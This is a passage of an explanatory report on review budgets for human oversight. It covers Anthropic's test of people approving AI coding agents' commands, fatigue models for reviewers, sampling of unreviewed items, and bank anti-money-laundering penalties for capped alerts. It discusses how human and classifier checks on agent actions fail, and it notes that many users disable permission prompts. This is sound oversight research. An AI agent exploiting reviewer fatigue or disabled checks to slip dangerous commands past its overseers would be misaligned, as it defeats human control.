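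A newer experiment by Anthropic tested people who approve the actions of AI agents. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it would measure. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

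Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Because even fresh testers missed about 83%, shorter sessions alone would still leave most dangerous commands undetected.

Anthropic does not say whether it chose the position of the dangerous command at random. If it did not, the testers who saw it after 50 prompts may have been those who clicked through prompts fastest. The testers also worked in a test environment, where a bad command could not damage anything of theirs, so they may have been less careful than developers working on their own code. But people who know they are being evaluated often take more care than usual. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, which it used to justify making its classifier the default.

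The experiment cannot separate fatigue from habituation, because a tester who has answered 50 prompts has both worked longer and seen more harmless requests. Researchers could separate the two by keeping the number of prompts constant and varying the share that are dangerous. If habituation is the main cause, lowering the score cutoff harms accuracy more than the extra work alone would, because most of the added alerts are false alarms and reviewers come to expect more of them.

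Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, explain habituation with a psychological theory that people handle routine decisions quickly and automatically and do not easily switch to careful reasoning mid-task. A reviewer who has approved a long run of harmless commands may therefore respond to a dangerous one just as automatically. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers and training them to recognise signs of fatigue. They also warn that people who rely on automation for long periods can lose the skills they need to catch its mistakes, which a daily limit on reviews would not prevent. They argue from earlier research and do not measure how much rotation helps.

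### What approval rates can show

Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's account of how it built auto mode. A later figure was 97%. Careful and careless reviewers can both produce rates this high.

Suppose that a share $d$ of requests is dangerous, and that a reviewer rejects a share $q$ of the dangerous requests and a share $f$ of the harmless ones. The approval rate is then

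$$1 - dq - (1-d)f$$

If 1% of requests are dangerous, a reviewer who rejects 90% of the dangerous requests and 2.1% of the harmless ones has an approval rate of 97%. A reviewer who rejects 3% of all requests at random has the same approval rate but catches only 3% of the dangerous ones. A manager who sees only approval rates cannot tell the two reviewers apart. A test with planted commands, like the one Anthropic ran, measures $q$ directly.

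Anthropic also compares permission requests for single commands with plans, which are an agent's proposals for a whole task. Users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission requests, which shows that they do not approve everything automatically. But a user may reject a safe plan because another approach would be better, so the higher rejection rate for plans is weak evidence that users neglect dangerous commands.

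The rise from 93% to 97% is equally hard to interpret. Users may have become less careful, or agents may have made fewer bad requests. The approval rate also leaves out prompts that users have turned off, and someone who finds the prompts tiresome may stop reviewing altogether. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have at some point turned off permission checks or told the program to stop asking about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

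### Matching alerts to reviewers

If reviewers are good at different kinds of alerts, a team can improve its decisions without adding reviews by assigning alerts to suit their strengths. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method for this called DeCCaF. A classifier estimates the probability that each alert is fraud, and another model estimates how likely each reviewer is to decide the alert correctly. A solver then uses these estimates to divide a batch of alerts among the reviewers and the classifier.

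Let $P_{ij}$ be the estimated probability that option $j$ gives the correct decision on alert $i$. An option is either one of the analysts or an automatic decision to accept or reject. If $A_{ij}$ is 1 when alert $i$ goes to option $j$ and 0 otherwise, the solver looks for

$$\max_A \sum_i \sum_j P_{ij}A_{ij} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_j A_{ij} = 1 \text{ for each alert}, \quad \sum_i A_{ij} = H_j \text{ for each analyst}$$

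where $H_j$ is the number of alerts that analyst $j$ will handle. (The published equation has a minimum instead of a maximum, apparently by mistake.) The team sets these limits for each batch, so it does not have to retrain the models when someone is on holiday.

Assigning the whole batch together is important because giving each alert in turn to the best available reviewer can lower the team's overall accuracy. Suppose Ana has a 95% chance of being right about the first alert and a 90% chance on the second, while Ben's chances are 90% and 60%, and each can take one alert. If Ana takes the first alert because she is the better judge of it, Ben must take the second, and the expected number of correct decisions is 1.55. If Ben takes the first and Ana the second, it is 1.80.

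The model of the analysts can learn from ordinary records, in which only one person decided each past alert. It covers the whole team and takes the analyst's identity as an input, so it can use other analysts' decisions when an analyst has little history. During training, Alves and colleagues give more weight to the more expensive kind of mistake.

Alves and colleagues tested DeCCaF on synthetic bank-account applications based on real ones, with nine simulated analysts. They compared it with random assignment and with a simpler method that gives each alert to the analyst with the best estimated chance of being right, among those with capacity left. In one scenario, wrongly rejecting an honest applicant cost 5.7% as much as accepting a fraudulent one. Errors in that scenario cost as much as 4.0 missed frauds per 100 alerts under random assignment, 3.63 under the simpler method, and 3.40 under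 DeCCaF. Across all six scenarios, they report an average saving of 8.4%.

In the two scenarios where wrong rejections carried the smallest penalty, the model was worse than chance at predicting when an analyst would be right. DeCCaF did no better than random assignment in one of them but did better in the other, possibly because it could also control which alerts were left to the classifier. A company should therefore check that it can predict its analysts' mistakes before using those predictions to assign work.

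The method can also make good analysts look bad. If the system gives the hardest alerts to the most skilled analyst, that person's measured accuracy may fall below that of colleagues with easier alerts. Alves and colleagues suggest giving every analyst some randomly chosen alerts, which would allow a fair comparison and provide data for retraining.

DeCCaF works within a workload limit but doesn't include a way to choose one. It assumes that an analyst is equally accurate on the first and last alerts of the day.

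### Allowing for fatigue

Zhang and colleagues drop that assumption in a method called FALCON, which divides a series of cases between one person and an AI classifier. In their model, the person's accuracy depends on $\rho$, the number of cases the person has already handled in a session of $L$ cases:

$$w(\rho) = \begin{cases} w_0 + (w_{\text{peak}} - w_0)\left(\dfrac{\rho}{\hat\rho L}\right)^2 & \text{up to } \rho = \hat\rho L \\[2ex] w_{\text{base}} + \dfrac{w_{\text{peak}} - w_{\text{base}}}{1 + \exp[k(\rho - \bar\rho L)]} & \text{afterwards} \end{cases}$$

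A reviewer's accuracy starts at $w_0$, rises to $w_{\text{peak}}$ as they warm up, then falls towards $w_{\text{base}}$. The fractions $\hat\rho$ and $\bar\rho$ determine when accuracy peaks and when it falls fastest, and $k$ determines how steep the fall is. With one of the paper's example settings and a session of 100 cases, accuracy is 90% at the start, close to 100% after five cases, about 77% after 50 and 70% after 80.

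Only the cases sent to the reviewer add to fatigue, so each assignment affects the reviewer's accuracy on later cases. FALCON therefore learns by trial and error over whole sessions, choosing between the reviewer and the AI based on the case and the number of cases the reviewer has already handled. During training, a penalty on human reviews rises whenever the reviewer receives too many cases. The size of this penalty roughly reflects the value of one more review.

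Zhang and colleagues compared FALCON with four methods that ignore fatigue on a standard set of photographs. The table shows roughly each method's average accuracy over all possible ways to divide the work between the person and the AI, after the method trained on the pattern of fatigue used in the test.

| Simulated person | Best rival | FALCON |
|---|---|---|
| Stays accurate | 78.8 | 79.6 |
| Normal fatigue | 73.1 | 76.9 |
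| Rapid fatigue | 67.4 | 72.4 |

The method's advantage grows from 0.8 to 5.0 points as fatigue gets worse, which is expected if it works for the reason the researchers give. On three other image datasets, it beat the best rival by 0.9 to 1.5 points.

These tests used simulated people who tired according to the formula that FALCON was designed for. The test based on Cowley and Gale's radiologists used only their curve, with simulated decisions on different images. The simulations also treat every case as equally difficult and equally tiring, whereas a real analyst might find one complicated fraud more exhausting than ten simple alerts. Nor do the simulated people recover during a session.

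When the person gets tired, FALCON gives more of the work to the AI. This makes sense for the photographs, where the AI is right about 65% of the time and an exhausted person only 40% to 50%. It makes less sense where unreviewed items are let through, because even a tired reviewer may catch some of the harmful ones.

### A simulated approval gate

Turan applies these ideas to AI agents, and credits FALCON with the idea of a reviewer whose accuracy depends on workload. He labelled 125 possible actions of a coding agent, 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block. He counts the last two groups, 83 actions in all, as dangerous. His guard escalates the higher-scoring actions to a simulated reviewer, who catches a dangerous action with probability

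$$r(\ell) = \max\big(0.2,\; 1 - 0.02 \times \max(0,\; \ell - C)\big)$$

where $\ell$ is the number of reviews so far and $C$ is the number the reviewer can do before accuracy starts to fall. With $C = 25$, the reviewer is perfect for the first 25 reviews, catches 60% of dangerous actions at the 45th, and catches 20% from the 65th onwards.

Turan varied the guard's cutoff to find the escalation rate that let the fewest dangerous actions through.

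| Reviews before accuracy falls | Best escalation rate | Dangerous actions let through at that rate | Dangerous actions let through if all are escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In every row, escalating everything is worse than escalating about two-thirds of the actions. The best escalation rate is still far above the point where accuracy starts to fall. With $C = 25$, the best rate produces 80 reviews, the last 15 of them at the lowest accuracy. A reviewer who catches one dangerous action in five is still better than a guard that lets them all run, as long as more important actions are reviewed first.

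The harm from extra reviews depends on their order, because in this model a review reduces accuracy only on the reviews after it. If the reviewer took the riskiest actions first, adding low-risk ones at the end could not increase the number of dangerous actions let through. With perfect ranking and $C = 25$, about 37% of them would get through when everything is escalated, compared with 42% in the table. But agents usually propose actions one at a time and wait for an answer, so a reviewer can rarely sort a day's actions in advance. The simulation also suggests that deliberately overloading the reviewer makes the problem worse.

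Turan assumed the fatigue curve in his simulation instead of measuring it, and he acknowledges that the main result follows from that assumption. Two-thirds of the simulated actions count as dangerous, while most real requests are harmless, so the best escalation rate for ordinary work could be very different. The simulation therefore cannot show whether fatigue justifies letting excess actions through.

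The labels are also uncertain because they are one person's judgments. To estimate how much reviewers would disagree, Turan asked a language model to label the actions as three characters, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about rules. Their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The majority label matched Turan's own for 74% of the actions. Human reviewers might agree more or less than these characters did.

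The least realistic assumption may be that a fresh reviewer never misses anything. Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous commands even early in a session. Turan proposes a study of real reviewers to measure how their accuracy changes with workload. A company could collect similar evidence by planting harmless test requests at random points in its reviewers' sessions and recording how many they catch.

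## Measuring what falls below the cutoff

Planted test requests measure how often reviewers miss harm in the items they open, but they don't measure harm in the items nobody opens, which are usually the great majority.

### Why the misses stay hidden

A team learns whether an item was harmful mainly by reviewing it, so its records mostly cover items that its model picked out. Researchers call this problem selective labels. *The Selective Labels Problem* gives the example of bail, where a court learns whether a defendant will return for trial only if the judge releases them. Doctors know a similar problem as verification bias. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) explains that estimates of how well a cheaper test works can be wrong if only some patients get the definitive test for a disease.

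Suppose a team reviews 100 payments a day and finds 30 frauds, while another 70 frauds go through unreviewed. (These figures are invented, as are those in the payment and alert examples below.) The true recall is 30%. But if the team calculates recall from its reviewed payments, it gets 100%, because the records include only the frauds that reviewers found. The team also can't tell from these records whether a new model would do better. If the new model ranks one of the other 70 frauds first, the team has no label confirming that the payment was fraudulent. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes this as the core difficulty, since the evaluation data come from the system that the team wants to improve.

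Retraining can make the problem permanent. Suppose criminals start sending fake invoices to small businesses, and 2% of invoice payments are now fraudulent. The model was trained on older data and gives these payments a fraud probability of 0.1%, so they all fall below the cutoff and nobody reviews them. If engineers retrain the model at the end of the month using only reviewed payments, the new data contain no invoice payments to correct the 0.1% estimate. If they include unreviewed payments and label them genuine, the estimate falls further, because all 5,000 of the month's invoice payments are labeled genuine even though 100 were fraudulent. Either way, the next month's invoice payments also go unreviewed. Meanwhile, the model gets better at detecting the kinds of fraud that reviewers do check, so its measured precision may rise.

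Cardholders eventually report many missed card frauds, so the bank learns about them even if no one reviewed the alerts. Money laundering, by contrast, has no victim who checks a statement, and a harmful change that an AI agent makes to a program may go unnoticed for months.

Statistical corrections can help only where some labels exist. A common method gives extra weight to reviewed items that resemble unreviewed ones, but if reviewers have checked no invoice payments, it has no reviewed payments of that kind to weight. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections often fail for selective labels even when the data include everything the decision-makers knew. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gets exact answers only by assuming,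 among other things, that every kind of case has some chance of being labeled. Without such assumptions, it gives only a range of possible answers.

Differences between decision-makers can sometimes supply the missing labels. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses cases that are assigned to decision-makers more or less at random, so another decision-maker might have labelled a case that one left unlabelled. This could work for a bank whose branches set their own cutoffs. It doesn't help when one model applies the same cutoff to every alert, because then no reviewer sees the alerts below it.

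### Sampling the unreviewed items

Below-cutoff testing creates the missing labels by sending some excluded items to review, as U.S. Bank did with its money-laundering alerts. The simplest version picks items at random. If reviewers check a random 200 of 10,000 excluded items and find two harmful ones, the team estimates that 1% of the 10,000, or about 100, are harmful.

A team may prefer to check more items just below the cutoff, where it expects more harm. It can do this with stratified sampling, which divides the items into groups and samples each group at its own rate. To estimate the total, the team then has to weight each harmful item by its chance of selection. If $S$ is the sample, $y_i$ is 1 for a harmful item and 0 for a harmless one, and $p_i$ is the probability that item $i$ enters the sample, the estimated number of harmful items is

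$$\hat H = \sum_{i \in S} \frac{y_i}{p_i}$$

The Horvitz-Thompson estimator counts an item with a one-in-90 chance of selection as 90 items if it is selected and as none otherwise, so on average the item counts as one. The estimate is therefore right on average, provided that every item has some chance of selection.

| Group | Unreviewed items | Sampled | Harmful items found | Weight | Estimated harmful items |
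|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the cutoff | 1,000 | 100 | 4 | 10 | 40 |
| All lower scores | 9,000 | 100 | 1 | 90 | 90 |

The weighted estimate is 130 harmful items. A team that forgot the weights would find five harmful items in 200, or 2.5%, and wrongly estimate 250.

The estimate is also very uncertain, with a standard error of about 91, because most of it depends on a single item. If reviewers had not drawn that item, the estimate would have been 40. Sampling 36 items from the upper group and 164 from the lower one would reduce the standard error to about 76, but the team would then expect to find about three harmful items instead of five.

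### When the sample finds nothing

Suppose a team reviews 300 random items from the 10,000 and finds none that is harmful. If a share $p$ of the items were harmful, the probability of such a clean sample would be about $(1-p)^{300}$. This probability falls to 5% when

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099$$

The 95% upper bound is therefore about 1%, so the 10,000 items could still include about 100 harmful ones. Medical researchers approximate this bound with the rule of three, which sets it at $3/n$ after $n$ cases without an event. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule for samples of more than 30 and warns against concluding from zero events that a treatment is harmless.

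The bound allows for as many as 100 harmful items, but there may be none. To rule out even ten, a team would need a much larger sample, since it takes about 2,600 random reviews to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the ten.

The rule also applies to subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out for drug trials. If only 60 of the 300 sampled payments were invoice payments, the bound for those is 5%. A clean overall sample can therefore miss a serious problem in one product. The bound also applies to the share of items missed, not the size of the losses, so it is of little use if one missed item could bankrupt the company.

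This assumes that reviewers recognise harm when they see it. If they recognise only half of the harmful items they open, the upper bound doubles to about 2%, or 200 items. With reviewers like Anthropic's testers, who caught about 17% of dangerous commands even when fresh, there could be almost 600 harmful items even if a sample of 300 came back clean. A team should measure its reviewers' detection rate before it relies on a clean sample, and give them more time for sampled items if the rate is low. It should also mix the sampled items into the normal queue unmarked, since reviewers who know that an item scored low may expect it to be harmless.

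### Reviews chosen for learning

Most items in a random sample are of kinds that the team already understands. Lykouris and Weng instead choose some posts for review based on what the platform would learn from them. Their rule raises the cutoff as the review queue grows, and it needs an estimate of the average harm of each type of post. A new type has no labels from which to make that estimate.

A standard solution is to estimate the value of reviewing unfamiliar types optimistically. The platform takes the average value from a type's past reviews and adds a margin that shrinks with more reviews. A type with few labels then looks valuable to review, so reviewers check it and the uncertainty falls. Lykouris and Weng show that this method can fail completely.

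In one simulation, half of all text posts are harmful, and each stays in circulation for 10,000 periods. Videos circulate for only 1,000 periods, but 95% of them are harmful. Even on the most optimistic estimate, the platform stops adding videos to the review queue once eight are waiting, while the limit for texts is at least 36. Reviewers take from the longer queue, which is always text, so they never check any of the roughly 38,000 videos expected over 100,000 periods. Without labels, the platform's estimate of the videos' harm stays at zero, so it leaves them all up.

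A harmful post does 1 unit of harm per period and a harmless one does 1 unit of good. If the platform knew the averages, it would remove every video, and reviewing one would be worth only 50 units, compared with 5,000 for a text, so preferring texts is correct for any single review. But on average, keeping a video does 950 units of harm and removing it loses 50 units of good, so learning that videos are usually harmful saves 900 units on every later video. Optimistic estimates leave out this benefit because they count only a review's effect on the post under review.

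Lykouris and Weng put the posts they want labels for into a separate, label-driven queue, which reviewers clear first. A type of post qualifies if its average harm could plausibly be either well above or well below zero. Types with average harm almost certainly close to zero don't qualify, because a wrong decision on them has little effect. In the simulation, the system using this rule soon identified videos as harmful.

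Allowing only one such post at a time means the platform learns from each label before requesting another, so the total number of label-driven reviews grows at most logarithmically with time. Without this limit, a sudden surge in an unfamiliar type of post could take up the reviewers' whole day, because every post of that type would qualify for review until the first labels came back.

Lykouris and Weng also criticise setting aside some reviewers to label posts separately, because this can waste capacity and can't adapt to changes in arrivals. That is a fair objection to using a fixed share of capacity for training data. But their method assumes that the average harm of each type of post never changes. Once the platform is confident that a type is harmless, it stops asking for labels, and it may not notice if criminals start using that type later. The method also doesn't estimate how much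 harm the platform is missing. A random sample can reveal such changes and provide that estimate, so a team has reason to combine random sampling with their method.

### A test on tax audits

Tax authorities have long used both kinds of selection. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits the returns that look most likely to under-report tax, and separately audits a stratified random sample of about 15,000 returns a year. It uses the random audits to estimate the tax gap (the difference between tax owed and tax paid) and to train one of its risk models.

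In *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022) worked with the IRS to test whether one set of audits could serve both purposes. They used the random audits from 2006 to 2014, so they knew the result of every return. Each year, a simulated agency chose 600 of more than 10,000 returns, received the results a year later, and estimated the average under-reported tax across all the returns.

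The researchers' own method, adaptive bin sampling, groups returns by predicted under-reporting. It picks a group at random, favoring riskier groups, then a return at random within it. Because every selection has a known probability, the agency can use the Horvitz-Thompson weights. A single setting shifts the method between nearly uniform sampling and a strong focus on risky returns.

The table shows totals over the whole period. The bias is the average error of the estimate over 20 repetitions on different subsets of the data, and the spread is its standard deviation.

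| Selection of audits | Under-reported tax found | Bias | Spread | Audits finding less than $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predictions only | $43.6M | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Highest predictions plus a random share, estimate from the model | $41.3M | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| The same audits, estimate from the random share only | $41.3M | 4.3% | 37.4% | 38.3% |
| Adaptive bin sampling | $41.5M | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
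| Random only | $12.7M | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |

Adaptive bin sampling found about 5% less tax than pure ranking, a difference within the margin of error, and almost eliminated the bias of the model's estimate. A 10% random share reduced that bias by a factor of more than 2.5.

Adaptive bin sampling had low bias, but any one of its estimates could still be far off. Its typical error, combining bias and spread, was about 31%, compared with 10% for the model that learned from a random share and 19% for pure ranking. Henderson and colleagues still prefer their method because public agencies often need estimates that are provably right on average. A fraud team without that obligation might reasonably choose the model's estimate and use the random share to check it. But the team can't use pure ranking and assume that the error is about 16%, because the researchers could measure that error only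 with random audits across the whole population.

The test probably also made pure ranking look better than it would in practice. Every method began with two years of random audits, so even pure ranking started with about 1,200 labels from randomly chosen returns. The model's predictions were noisy enough that it kept selecting many ordinary returns by accident, and the researchers warn that this accidental sampling may not suffice in a larger population. They also ignored misreporting that auditors miss, which the IRS adjusts for separately.

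### What a reserved share costs

Each sampled review displaces one from higher up the list. On an ordinary day, the team with 120 reviews a day reviews all its $500 and $120 alerts and skips 200 alerts worth $30 each. If it reserves 10% of its capacity for random checks of the skipped alerts, it gives up 12 reviews worth $120 each and gains 12 worth $30 each. This reduces the loss the team prevents by $1,080 a day, or just under 4%.

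Sampled reviews also affect the people under review. Critics say the IRS's random audits burden honest taxpayers, and more than half of the random audits in the test found less than $200. A bank can reduce this burden by checking a sampled payment against its own records before phoning the customer.

The sample shows whether the skipped alerts are really worth only $30 on average, an estimate that comes from the same model used to skip them. If the model is wrong and the true average is $200, the team is reviewing the wrong alerts and should probably hire more reviewers, but its ordinary records would not show this. A team that raises its cutoff also needs a sample. Past reviews can show what the higher cutoff would have missed last month, but once the cutoff changes, those alerts are no longer reviewed, and without a sample the team can't tell whether the new cutoff is still safe.

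### How many reviews to reserve

The size of the sample matters more than its share of review capacity. If a random sample of 300 items from below the cutoff contains no true positives, the upper bound on the true-positive rate there is about 1%, whether the sample comes from 10,000 items or 10 million. A team with 120 reviews a day needs 25 days to collect 300 if it reserves 10% of them for sampling, while a team with 3,000 reviews a day needs ten days if it reserves 1%. Small teams must therefore give up a larger share of their capacity or accept slower and less certain answers.

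A team can first decide the lowest rate of missed harm that would make it change its cutoff, and how quickly it needs to know. A margin of error that suits one purpose may be useless for another. US federal guidelines from 2018 asked agencies to estimate the percentage of improper payments to within three percentage points. If about 1% of unreviewed items are usually harmful, an estimate with that margin can't reliably distinguish a typical month from one in which 3% are harmful.

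During a surge, managers should keep at least some of the reserved reviews, even though they will be tempted to use them on the backlog, because the surge may come from a new kind of attack that the model scores too low. If they have to cut the sample, they can lower the sampling rate in every group but should keep each rate above zero so that the weighted estimate still covers all the unreviewed items.

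Random selection also makes review harder to predict. If a bank only ranks payments, a fraudster can avoid review by keeping each theft small. If it also reviews 12 random payments out of 10,000 that the ranking left out, each theft has a 0.12% chance of review, which would hardly deter a single theft. But a scheme of 1,000 such payments has about a 70% chance that reviewers see at least one, and one confirmed fraud can lead them to the rest. The selection has to be random because a criminal could learn to avoid a rule such as checking every thousandth payment.

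## Banks that set alert volume by staffing

US law requires banks to monitor payments for signs of money laundering and to file a suspicious activity report with the government when they find any. In 2018 the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that enforces this law, penalised U.S. Bank, partly because it had limited its alerts to the number its staff could review. From 2007, the bank had tested whether it was missing money laundering among the alerts it did not review. The tests found a great deal, but in April 2012 the bank stopped testing instead of reviewing more alerts. A fixed review budget is the same kind of limit, so the case is relevant to when a bank may legally use one.

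### How the caps worked

The fullest accounts are FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) and the U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint* (2018). The complaint consists of allegations, but the bank's parent company admitted in a separate agreement that the bank had wilfully failed to maintain an effective programme and to report suspicious transactions.

U.S. Bank monitored transactions with a commercial system called SearchSpace. One of its tools, Security Blanket, scored each month's account activity, added up the scores for each account or customer, and raised alerts on the highest totals. On the vendor's recommendation, the bank set it to produce a fixed number of alerts a month. Under this top-k ranking, a customer with a high score got no alert if enough other customers scored higher, and the U.S. Department of Justice objected to this. Although the bank was growing, it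 reduced the number of alerts from 1,500 a month in 2004 to 500 by 2009.

The other tool was a set of 22 rules, called Queries, that looked for particular signs of suspicious activity. The bank capped alerts from the six Queries that produced the most. It also blocked Queries from producing an alert on any account that had already produced one in the previous 90 days. A second alert on an account that someone has just checked may add little, but the bank applied the 90-day rule however suspicious the new activity was, even if the first alert had led to a report. According to FinCEN, a review of three Queries concluded that the rule had suppressed about 6,888 "productive" alerts in 2013. The figure in the complaint is "as many as 6,000".

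The bank also did not review all the alerts it generated. In June 2013, its monitoring of wire transfers flagged more than 57,000 customers, some possibly counted twice, and investigators reviewed fewer than 100.

For much of this time the bank had 25 to 30 investigators. In 2012, with over $340 billion in assets, it had 30 according to FinCEN and 32 according to the complaint. It paid them less than the market rate, and competitors hired them away. In December 2009 the bank's anti-money-laundering officer warned the chief compliance officer that the staff was "stretched dangerously thin" and forecast a 47% increase in alerts. The anti-money-laundering officer raised the staffing problem again in April 2010. The bank kept its caps for several more years because, as FinCEN found, they allowed it to employ fewer people.

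### What the bank was missing

Investigators tested the Query limits by reviewing samples of alerts from just below them. When senior management learned of the caps in 2014, the bank hired a consultant, who took further samples. Under a 2015 order from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, U.S. Bank also re-examined some of its old transactions, a process regulators call a look-back.

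| Check | Items examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bank's tests of Queries, year to November 2011 | Alerts just below the limits | 50% on average led to a report |
| Consultant's sample for Queries, 2013 | 68 accounts | 26 productive (38%) |
| Consultant's sample for Security Blanket | 97 accounts | 21 productive (22%) |
| Look-back | 24,179 alerts | 2,121 reports (9%) |

The percentages measure different things. The bank's tests covered the alerts nearest the limits, where suspicious activity should be most common, so the 50% does not apply to everything the caps suppressed. The complaint gives a range of 30% to 80% for the same tests. The consultant called an account productive or potentially productive if there was no reasonable explanation for the activity, which is a looser standard than the one for filing a report. The look-back also covered failures unrelated to the caps, such as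 money transfers the bank had left out of its monitoring system.

FinCEN attributes 1,528 of the 2,121 late reports to alert suppression, and those 1,528 cover more than $318 million of transactions. The true number of missed reports must be higher, because each part of the look-back examined only six months.

The caps also look badly divided between the two tools. The consultant estimated that the bank would have filed 561 more reports if it had kept the Security Blanket limit at 1,000 from April 2006 to December 2008 instead of cutting it to 500. The higher limit would have added at most 16,500 alerts over those 33 months, so at least 3.4% of them would have led to a report. If the true figure was close to 3.4%, an extra Query review was far more likely to lead to a report than an extra Security Blanket review, and the same 30 investigators could have found more by moving from Security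 Blanket alerts to Query alerts. The figures come from different years, but the consultant's two samples suggest the same conclusion. A single ranked list would have avoided this problem, although the team would still have been too small.

A team is almost certainly too small when about half of the next alerts in line would lead to legally required reports. Some employees wanted to lower the thresholds for this reason. The officer in charge had warned in 2009 that a regulator could "very easily argue" that the test results called for more reviews. The bank ended the tests instead. FinCEN concluded that it did so because the tests showed a continuing problem the bank was not addressing.

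Managers also hid the caps. The OCC had warned the bank several times against fitting its monitoring to the size of its staff. When new officials took over the programme in 2012, their predecessors told them that regulators knew about the bank's practices and had at least tacitly approved them. In 2013 employees listed the caps as a risk in a presentation prepared for the chief executive, and the chief compliance officer removed the references.

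### The penalties and an earlier warning

FinCEN set its penalty at $185 million but agreed to treat it as paid once the bank had paid the Treasury $70 million and the parent company had forfeited the agreed $528 million to the Justice Department. The OCC also imposed a $75 million penalty. These amounts overlap, so adding the three agencies' figures overstates the cost. Bethencourt puts the total at more than $613 million in *FinCEN Fines Former Compliance Executive for AML Failures*.

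The penalties covered the caps as well as the bank's neglect of high-risk customers and about 5,000 inaccurate reports on cash transactions, so it is impossible to say how much the bank would have been fined for a capped alert system alone. FinCEN counted the bank's cooperation and its later spending on staff and technology in its favour. It counted against the bank that the industry had already been told that FinCEN considered staff-based caps on alerts reckless. An early warning came in 2010, when FinCEN acted against Wachovia, another large bank that had limited alerts to suit its staffing. Recklessness matters because a civil violation of this law counts as wilful if the bank acted with reckless disregard, even if it did not know that it was breaking the law.

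In 2020 FinCEN also fined Michael LaFontaine, U.S. Bank's former chief operational risk officer, $450,000 for failing to prevent the violations, according to its press release. Banking Dive reported that FinCEN's director said subordinates and regulators had warned LaFontaine that capping alerts was "dangerous and ill-advised". According to the trade association ACFCS, some compliance specialists doubted that the fine was legal because they believed only a bank's anti-money-laundering officer and its board answer for gaps in the programme. FinCEN says its powers cover both institutions and individuals. The lesson for a manager who inherits or approves a cap is to act on warnings about it, or at least to pass them on.

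### The word "solely"

In its examination procedures, the FFIEC tells examiners to verify that a bank has enough staff to review its alerts. It adds that the volume of alerts and investigations "should not be tailored solely to meet existing staffing levels".

On its own, the second instruction allows a bank to consider staffing among other factors. For example, a bank that has decided to lower a cutoff could reasonably wait a month while it trains new investigators. But the two instructions together are much more restrictive, because a bank that must have enough staff for its alerts can't treat its staff size as fixed and set the number of alerts to match.

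The word "solely" also makes the rule easy to satisfy on paper, because almost any bank can give a second reason for a cap. U.S. Bank could have cited its vendor's advice. Examiners therefore need evidence of what determined the number. At U.S. Bank they had an employee's note, written no later than 2007 according to the U.S. Department of Justice, that the number of Query alerts the team worked was "increasingly based solely on staffing levels". They also had the test results. A bank can hardly claim to have set a limit by risk if it keeps the limit when half the alerts just below it lead to reports.

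The online manual still included the sentence about staffing in December 2025. FinCEN's April 2026 proposal for new rules on banks' programmes does not cover reforms to the manual, according to Mondaq's *FinCEN’s Revisions To AML/CFT Program* (2026). The manual can lag behind other guidance, though. The same procedures include checking whether a bank documents its decisions not to file a report, but FinCEN confirmed in 2025 that banks don't have to, according to Gibson Dunn's *2025 Year-End Developments in Anti-Money Laundering*. Deleting the sentence about staffing would not make understaffing legal, because the manual is guidance for examiners and the penalties against U.S. Bank rested on the law and its regulations.

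### Fixed cutoffs set to limit the workload

Two recent cases suggest that using a fixed cutoff instead of a cap doesn't help a bank avoid U.S. Bank's trouble if the bank chooses the cutoff to keep the workload down.

In December 2024, the OCC (2024) found that Bank of America had failed to set appropriate thresholds for turning alerts into investigations and had put too few resources into the investigations. Further penalties followed in October 2026. FinCEN fined the bank $1.2 billion but credited toward it $750 million that the bank owed the OCC (IBTimes UK, *Bank of America Faces Massive Penalties After Regulators Identify Serious Anti-Money Laundering*, 2026). In FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2026), the bank admits the facts, which cover 2018 to mid-2025.

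Bank of America followed a pattern similar to U.S. Bank's. Validation reports repeatedly warned that some alerts below the threshold would have led the bank to file reports, according to Legal 500's *Record Penalty Against Bank Of America Demonstrates That Core AML Violations Remain* (2026). But when the bank recalibrated its system in 2021, it lowered the risk weights overall, describing the exercise in terms of "case load reduction" and a "permissible" loss of reports. It later adjusted the settings and found nearly 8,900 reports that it should have filed, covering about $4 billion. The bank expected the change to add about 16,000 investigations a month and require 750 more employees, according to UA.News' *Bank of America was fined $1.2 billion for systemic violations of financial* (2026). That is about 21 investigations a month for each new employee, or roughly one per working day.

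Merrill Lynch, Bank of America's brokerage, investigated groups of events only if they scored 20 or more. Its own analyses had shown since at least April 2020 that some lower-scoring groups would have led to reports, but it did not change the cutoff until December 2023. The Securities and Exchange Commission fined it $7.5 million, according to InvestmentNews' *Merrill Lynch, BofA's brokerage arm, hit with $7.5M SEC fine over missed*.

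A fixed cutoff and a cap can therefore fail in the same way. Each of the three firms knew from its own tests what it was missing and took years to act. Legal 500 advises other banks to set an objective tolerance for missed cases, which Bank of America lacked for most of the period. A tolerance also permits some missed cases, but presumably a bank should derive it from the risk and then hire enough people to meet it, whereas Bank of America was trying to reduce its caseload.

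### Ranking alerts and suppressing them

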